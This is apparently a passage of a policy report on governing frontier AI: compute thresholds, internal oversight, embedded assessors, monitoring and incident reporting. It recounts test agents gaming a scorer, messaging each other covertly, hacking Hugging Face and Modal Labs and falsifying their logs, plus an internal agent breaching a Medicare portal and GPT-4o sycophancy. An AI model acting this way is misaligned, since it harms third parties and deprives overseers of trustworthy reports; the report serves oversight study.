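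The measures also become available in a useful order. A regulator could require developers to notify it of any planned training run above a compute threshold. It could then bring the tests forward if the loss is unexpectedly low, and use the test results to decide which safeguards the model needs. The regulator would know about the model early enough to prepare, without treating the compute figure as proof of danger.

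Kaplan proposes something close to this. Loss would stay as an early warning, alongside a capability index taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Assessors working inside each company would check the figures. But the proposal has no rule for combining the four measures, which leaves much room for dispute about whether a company has crossed a threshold.

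Some of the proposed measures describe a company instead of a model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. Tracking it across the company would close a gap in the present laws, since a developer with no single run above 10^26 may use many times that in a year. A threshold on a company's yearly total would be harder to avoid by training several efficient models, but it would not identify which model was dangerous.

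### Who can change a threshold

The European Commission has the most flexible powers. It can amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary law, and the AI Act names algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, extendable by another three. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by 36 per cent in three months and by 59 per cent in six, in addition to any fall while officials draft the act.

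The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its benchmark results and number of business users. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. These exceptions probably matter more than the threshold itself, because they let officials correct a mistake about one model without changing the rule for all models.

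In California, only the legislature can change the threshold of 10^26 operations. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. Any resulting bill still has to pass both houses and go to the governor. By the time the next annual recommendation is due, the compute needed for the same capability would have fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

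President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI allowed faster changes. It set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and required the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly. President Trump was able to revoke the whole order on his own in January 2025.

A legislature could avoid these delays by writing a schedule into the law that lowers the threshold sixfold every year. Starting from 10^25, the threshold would reach 10^23 in about two years and seven months. The Commission uses that level as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so almost every general-purpose model would then count as a systemic risk. The true rate of improvement could also lie anywhere between none and fiftyfold, so the law would be fixing a very uncertain estimate in place.

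Whether a compute threshold should fall or rise over time depends on the law's aim. If the law aims to control a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, the threshold should fall as that capability takes less compute to reach. If it aims to watch the few most capable models, the threshold should rise as those models use more compute, or small developers will end up with duties meant for the largest. The AI Act and SB 53 each use a single threshold for both aims. Separate triggers would allow a falling threshold for specific dangerous capabilities, based on tests, and a rising one for the companies at the frontier.

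Nobody has yet decided who would set or revise a common limit on loss. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki's proposal names no adjudicator. If each company keeps its own limit, it can also decide for itself that the milestone has been met.

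## Oversight inside the developer before release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a duty that begins at release would never have applied to it. A threshold that covers internal models determines when an authority may examine them, but someone still needs enough access to see what is happening, the freedom to report it, and the power to stop it.

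### The break-in at Hugging Face

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, the non-profit evaluator, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety.

On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, intending each agent to work alone. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises cannot be solved in the way the instructions require. Agents stuck on impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents left more than 70,000 messages and files there over the next five days.

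Much of this traffic was about how to trick the program that would score the agents. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. OpenAI made the break-in public on 21 July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the agents had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

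At least 20 per cent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied also showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions. About 7 per cent falsified some entries, though the investigators found only small trials of this. The false entries were meant to fool the scorer, but they would mislead a human inspector just as well. Anyone who relies on a developer's logs therefore has to consider whether the model could have changed them.

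OpenAI largely set the terms of the investigators' access. It fixed the period they would cover and agreed seven questions with them. The planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits. At first the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and on the last visit they received 1,196 that a simple search had found. To check that the larger set was complete, they drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for their authors in the set. They estimated that agents in the set had written well over 95 per cent of the board's traffic. The check was useful but not fully independent, because OpenAI had also supplied the copy of the message board.

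Wijk and colleagues could not question the research model itself. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they used about $400,000 of free computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it. Sol accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had lied to them.

The seven questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned remedies would. According to The Decoder, METR had argued that independent investigations should trace such behaviour to its causes and examine the remedies, though it accepted that this could take weeks or months. Outsiders therefore know a good deal about what the agents did in July, but much less about whether other agents will do the same. By September, AI companies could no longer guarantee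 that agents would stay inside their test environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

### The AI Act's research exemption

Lawyers disagree about whether European law applies to a test like this one. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts such testing beyond the Act's reach. In October, The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, after both had disclosed break-ins by their agents.

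The case for the exemption is strongest for the research model, since OpenAI did not plan to sell it. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that probably helps the Commission less than it seems to, because the Act appears to mean planned trials outside the laboratory and nobody planned this one. The Commission has a better argument in the Act's requirement that providers of the most advanced models address risks from development as well as from use, which would require little if everything before release were exempt. The exclusion also may not cover OpenAI's use of GPT-5.6 Sol at all, since that model is public.

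Even if the Commission is right about the law, its enforcement powers began on 2 August, three weeks after the attack. If the lawyers are right, a company could use a powerful model internally for years without the Act's duties applying. Computer crime law would still cover the break-in, but it does not let officials inspect the test beforehand.

### Safety frameworks

Companies have published safety frameworks for this stage, which describe the dangers they watch for and how they will respond to each. The frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take stated precautions if a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The staff who apply these documents can see everything the company knows. Anthropic's staff produce a risk report with a public and a private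 version, and the company still decides whether to continue or stop.

One of Anthropic's commitments concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the threshold in the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026. It has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
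2. The automation of research by AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic has found it hard to establish whether it meets them. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its findings on automated research. The report had relied partly on a staff survey that METR criticised for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this judgement than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate (stop registering improvements).

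*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was more doubtful. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

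METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

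The sentence published in August was defensible because the central estimate was below two. But most readers would have concluded that Anthropic was comfortably under its limit. When an estimate is this close to a threshold, the outcome depends on how the uncertainty is resolved, and a company applying its own framework can resolve it in its own favor. A stricter commitment would require the precautions unless the company could show that it was below the threshold.

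Frameworks are at least easy to revise. Anthropic introduced a new version of its framework two months after METR's criticism, faster than any legislature could have acted. But this also means that a company can change a target it might miss.

### Government access before release

Governments also began with voluntary access. OpenAI has supported outside evaluation of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes voluntary agreements with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its UK counterpart, AISI.

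A US executive order of June 2026 called for a wider voluntary framework, under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so on paper officials cannot block a model. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what officials test for or which results would worry them.

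Officials had meanwhile found another way to block models, through export controls. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed the controls that made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government cited a risk of jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards with specially written requests). *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* (Crosman, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the risk minimal. The models returned on 1 July. *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (Crosman, 2026) describes added safeguards, one of which passes requests that trigger the security controls to a different model, Opus 4.8. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

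An October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. Even people who want licensing have reason to object, because a licensing statute normally states what an applicant must show, how long officials may take and where to appeal. Anthropic had no published safety standard to meet in June, and its competitors could not learn from the case how to keep their own models on the market.

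Officials could answer that they had to act quickly and that publishing the details of a weakness would help attackers. The intervention lasted nineteen days, much less time than ordinary rule-making takes, and ended with stronger safeguards. But export controls were poorly suited to the stated danger, because they restrict which foreigners may receive a technology, and a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal.

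The 30-day window also does not cover models with no release date, such as the research model that attacked Hugging Face, because officials count the window back from that date. Access to such models would need one of the earlier triggers already discussed.

AI companies have proposed more formal systems. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June blueprint, OpenAI suggested requiring a CAISI evaluation before release. Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The protection would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish in time. Anthropic proposed a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that fails its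 tests. If no model could be released under that regime until officials had finished testing it, understaffing would instead delay releases, including those of safe models.

Both proposals need tests that do not exist yet. Khan notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. Until those methods exist, an agency that can block releases on such grounds would have to rely heavily on its officials' judgement.

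### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator whose access inside an AI company is comparable to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to using embedded assessors. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. The company had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

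Six METR staff have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, adds that their access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's own risk team and that the company encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gives its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, less access and narrower rights to publish.

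The table compares these arrangements with the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

| | METR at Anthropic | Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management | Seven questions about events from 26 June to 13 July | A scope agreed with each assessor |
| Pay | None, but free tokens | None, but free computing credits | METR accepts none for risk assessments |
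| Who publishes | METR, and Anthropic has no veto | The investigators | The assessors, though OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance, under the terms of October | Any non-public information | Confidential information |

*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for this work, though companies supply access and tokens. Under Anthropic's criteria, assessors cannot hold equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

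Publication has been harder to settle. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The terms Anthropic announced two days after that story look fairly generous. The company can demand redactions only in categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

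But the terms of METR's first large assessment at Anthropic allowed much broader redaction, and the company could remove any non-public information. The work began in August, before Anthropic announced the new terms. Later assessments will show how much narrower the categories are in practice.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and their combined work equalled that of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

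METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined score described earlier. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

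When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation would mean that the estimate of 1.9 is too high.

METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. On the simplest reading, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and would alone have taken Anthropic to roughly 1.7 times its old speed. Whether that meets the Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold depends on how strictly one reads its second condition, which requires only that automation be a plausible cause.

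Readers cannot check the most important part of this reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. Cotra notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing continued progress mainly to AI. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they also cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. METR reported that it had found no such bottleneck.

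The redacted evidence may not be decisive. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain about it. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where they are relying on METR's judgement. Without the assessors, readers would not know, for example, how close Anthropic's private estimate in August came to two.

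### Anthropic's own measures of AI-led research

Anthropic publishes several figures on the same question, and they differ widely because they measure different things.

| Measure | Result | Who produced it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the level of 2021 to 2024 | Anthropic | Counts quantity, whatever the quality |
| Share of AI research and development led by Claude, August 2026 | 26 per cent | Anthropic, using ratings from its own models | Depends on what counts as leading |
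| Speed-up that staff report from internal models | About 12 times | Anthropic staff, informally | People judge their own speed badly |
| Rise in capability scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR, using Anthropic's data | Falls to 1.4 with all developers included |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the first figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure still implies coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. That holds only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. In an October securities filing, Anthropic reported that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If capability was rising only about twice as fast as before, code volume is a very poor guide to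 the pace of research.

The 26 per cent figure also needs careful handling. Claude led this share of the work under human supervision in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Suppose that Claude's share took no human time at all and the other 74 per cent took people as long as before. They would finish the same work in 74 per cent of the time, which is a speed-up of

1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35.

The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could also be smaller, because supervision takes time and staff may give Claude the tasks that matter least. The steep rise since February is more informative than the share, if the rating method stayed the same.

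Staff estimates may seem wildly out of line with METR's finding, but Cotra gives a reason why they could both be right. New models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If only the methods are speeding up, they must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers' labour is in turn only one of the things needed to find better methods, since each idea also needs computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

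speed of finding methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

If computing power followed its previous trend, labour would have to become 4 to 9 times (2² to 3²) as productive. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and notes that this is close to the 12 times that staff report.

The match provides less support than it appears to, because the equal weights are an assumption. If labour counted for one-third instead of half, the range would be 8 to 27. METR's criticism in May also concerned staff reports of this kind and drew on earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. But the argument shows why a regulator shouldn't compare a twelvefold personal speed-up directly with a threshold of two for overall progress.

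### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, where regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks. The two are similar mainly in the access they provide. Examiners work inside the institution, see confidential information, and learn enough about the institution to ask better questions.

US law gives federal examiners the right to inspect a bank, and their agencies can order it to stop an unsafe practice. METR, by contrast, is at Anthropic by invitation and has no power to stop a training run. METR is freer to publish, however, since examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential.

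Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its authority, and METR is too close to the companies it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

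METR's record is evidence against the worst version of this charge. It rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report and publicly questioned the August one, which a captured assessor would have been unlikely to do. The ties may still have softened its judgements in ways that outsiders cannot detect. The argument about authority is harder to answer, because METR would have no right to stay if Anthropic ended the arrangement, though Anthropic would suffer some embarrassment.

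An AI assessor with a legal right of entry would also need the backing of an authority prepared to act on its findings. Federal Reserve supervisors had legal authority over Silicon Valley Bank and had seen many of its problems, but they did not force the bank to fix them in time. When the bank collapsed in March 2023, 31 of the supervisors' findings about its safety and soundness were still open.

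Khan suggests a more practical solution for redaction, in which companies file their unredacted safety reports confidentially with a regulator and someone other than the company rules on disputed redactions. The same rule could apply to assessors' reports. Competitors would still not see Anthropic's research data, but an official could check whether the redacted evidence supported METR's conclusion. Until such a rule exists, legislators can use their existing powers, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

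Public bodies could also do the assessments themselves. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers and thinks a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It would need skilled staff. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, stresses that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Assessing five companies as intensively as METR assessed Anthropic would take twelve or thirteen people working full-time, about a third of the staff in the AI Office's evaluation unit in August. By comparison, American regulators have stationed dozens of examiners at a single large bank.

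## Monitoring, incident reports and correction after release

Some faults in a model appear only once many people use it, so a company's own assessors can miss them before release. Evidence of those faults helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Someone has to notice the incident, recognise that it is serious, report it, find the cause, correct the fault and publish what other developers can learn. The table shows who does each step, the legal deadlines and what is often missing.

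| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | What commonly goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer, a customer or the victim | No fixed limit | Events in logs that nobody kept or read |
| Classification | The developer | Part of the reporting deadline | Near misses and harm below the legal threshold |
| Report | The developer | 24 hours to 15 days after it becomes aware | Notice to the victim and to other countries |
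| Investigation | Mainly the developer | In the EU, a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | Overwritten records, and causes that lie in training |
| Correction | The developer, and sometimes the victim | No fixed limit | Copies and outputs beyond the developer's control |
| Publication | The authority | Once a year in three US states | Names and technical details |

### Noticing that something has gone wrong

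Developers of hosted models watch use mainly through classifiers, programs that score requests and answers for signs of trouble such as hacking or weapons work. Suppose the hypothetical model Juniper handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 99 of those and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in every thousand. The number of false alarms each day is about

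10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000.

Only about 1 per cent of the flagged conversations are dangerous. If people spent three minutes on each flagged conversation, the developer would need more than 60 full-time reviewers. The developer can instead have a second, more capable model check the flagged conversations and pass on only the worst, but that model will also miss some dangerous ones.

Staff can also read a random sample, which may reveal problems that nobody built a classifier to find. But a small sample will usually miss rare problems, as in testing before release.

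Some misuse looks harmless in any single conversation. In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had split their work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that they worked for a security company. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent ten days tracing it, while banning accounts and warning affected organisations. The group had tried to break into about 30 targets and succeeded with a few.

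Several developers publish threat reports. Bengio and colleagues cite companies' security analyses as evidence that state-linked groups use AI in cyber operations. The reports are good evidence of attackers' methods but poor evidence of how often attacks happen, because they cover only campaigns that a company caught and chose to describe.

Privacy promises limit what developers can see. Some business customers have contracts that bar the developer from keeping records of their requests or the answers. A hospital or law firm has good reasons to want this. An automatic filter can still block a request as it arrives, but nobody can check a month later what happened.

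Clio, which Anthropic described in 2024, is a partial compromise between monitoring and privacy. A model summarises conversations and sorts the summaries into groups, and staff see only groups above a minimum size. This can reveal a new scam that hundreds of people are trying, but by design it hides a single dangerous user. Customers who run downloaded weights on their own machines send the developer no logs.

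Even a developer with every log can miss an incident. People familiar with the Hugging Face break-in told iTnews that OpenAI did not notice it until well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI (*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). The agents were OpenAI's own, so customer privacy did not prevent OpenAI from monitoring them.

### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which appears in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers four kinds of event:

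1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
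3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A model deceiving its developer is the only event on the list that can qualify before anyone is harmed. If a model breaks into a stranger's computer and reads some files, the event does not qualify unless it also meets one of the other conditions.

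The EU's AI Act has a broader definition. In Springlex's copy of the provision, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If Juniper encouraged a user's suicide over several months, the death could qualify as a serious incident in Europe, but it would be difficult to call it a loss of control under the American laws.

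Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the voluntary code of practice sets fixed deadlines for these reports. It also lists serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention separately.

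High-risk systems, such as hiring software, have their own reporting procedure under Article 73. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that their providers report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* adds that, under the draft guidance, providers in sectors with equivalent reporting rules would use Article 73 only to report violations of fundamental rights.

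| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
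| Illinois, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving the developer's model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |
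| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | National market surveillance authority |

All three states also set a 24-hour deadline for warning a suitable authority, such as the police, when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

New York gives a company 72 hours to report an incident. The period starts when the company formally determines that an incident has occurred, or when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition keeps the company from delaying the report by putting off the formal determination.

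The developer is the first to judge whether an event meets the definition. If it decides that the event does not, it sends officials no report that they could use to question the decision. Members of the public can also report incidents to all three states, but few people could recognise a model deceiving its own developer.

### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one incident from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

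OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. The email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing. OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file. The company had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

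Services Australia found OpenAI's email nearly 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. Its staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. According to Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken far too long. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the hack had potentially compromised three other government systems.

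Applying the reporting rules to this case takes some guesswork, because OpenAI may have known before 12 August. The table uses that date for every rule, including those not yet in force.

| Rule | Latest date for a report | Would the breach have qualified? |
|---|---|---|
| California | 27 August | Probably not |
| New York | 15 August | Probably not, and the law was not yet in force |
| Illinois | 15 August | Probably not, and the law was not yet in force |
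| EU code of practice | 17 August | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach |

Nobody has reported an injury, a billion-dollar loss or an attempt to deceive OpenAI, so the breach does not appear to meet the American definition. The agent's model would also have to exceed 10^26 operations to count as a frontier model. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same date for Illinois.

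The European case is less clear-cut. The code explicitly covers cyberattacks but does not define how serious a breach must be, and one involving a test file on a statistics server may not be serious enough. OpenAI could also dispute whether the AI Act applied, because the breach happened outside Europe and involved an internal agent, which could bring in the research exemption discussed earlier.

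Even a prompt report under any of these rules would have gone to authorities in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union. None of the reporting provisions requires the developer to notify the victim or a foreign government. Data-breach laws usually place the duty to notify on the organisation that lost the data, and Services Australia could not report a break-in it did not know about.

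A shorter deadline would have removed only part of the delay. The breach went unrecorded for up to 54 days, and OpenAI took another 29 to send the email. A 72-hour rule that covered the breach and required notice to the victim would have cut the 29 days to three. It would not have shortened the 54 days, because every deadline in the table starts when the developer becomes aware of the incident. A law meant to speed up detection has to require developers to look for breaches, for example by checking within a day or two whether any agent has connected to an outside system without permission.

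Where OpenAI sent its message also mattered. It wrote to an inbox meant for the public, and Services Australia handled the message as a possible software flaw. New York's law requires large developers to name three contacts who can answer officials' questions. Governments would need to offer developers a similar contact, an official on call who can recognise an AI incident and alert the right agencies.

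### Finding the cause

Under the code of practice, the developer's initial report must include the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence and the planned response. If some of this is missing, the developer must record the gap. The root cause analysis can follow later. The developer must provide updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The code treats an incident as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures, so a slow repair also delays the final report. *act legal* points out that the Commission's reporting template has no clear field to mark a report as initial, intermediate or final.

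California requires much less. A report must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. An official might learn from the report that a model deceived its developer, but not what in its training caused the deception.

The code recognises that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of an incident, so it asks developers to document information in advance and to keep incident records for at least five years. This is hard to reconcile with contracts under which the developer keeps no customer data. One compromise is to keep encrypted logs of the most powerful uses, such as agents with access to outside systems, and to open them only after a suspected incident.

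Even complete logs may not show what caused an incident. They record what an agent did and perhaps what it wrote while reasoning, but an investigator may also need the developer's training records and earlier versions of the model to find out why the agent behaved that way. Unless the developer gives outsiders access to these, it ends up investigating itself.

### Correcting the fault

Rolling back a model means replacing its current version with an earlier one. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse poor ideas. According to its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company released the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions two days later and on 28 April began a full rollback that took about a day. OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour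 was slightly off.

A rollback works only if the developer has kept an earlier version that doesn't share the fault. It can also bring back problems the update fixed, and customers may already have adjusted their software to the newer version.

Restriction is a narrower remedy than withdrawal, which stops every use at once. If Juniper sends money to the wrong suppliers, its developer can disable payments and leave the rest of the product running. The developer can also block certain requests or limit a risky tool to customers whose identity it has checked. Restriction is usually the sensible first step when staff know which use is dangerous but not yet why. Withdrawal suits faults that the developer can't isolate.

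Fixing the model may leave the victim exposed. Services Australia began securing its portal on 14 September, 87 days after the agent found a way in. Even if OpenAI had deleted the agent in June, anyone else could still have used the same opening. This is a strong reason to notify the victim before the investigation is complete.

The European Commission can act if a developer won't. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models directly or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or order its withdrawal or recall. The Next Web reports that the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. New York's maximum fine is $1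 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

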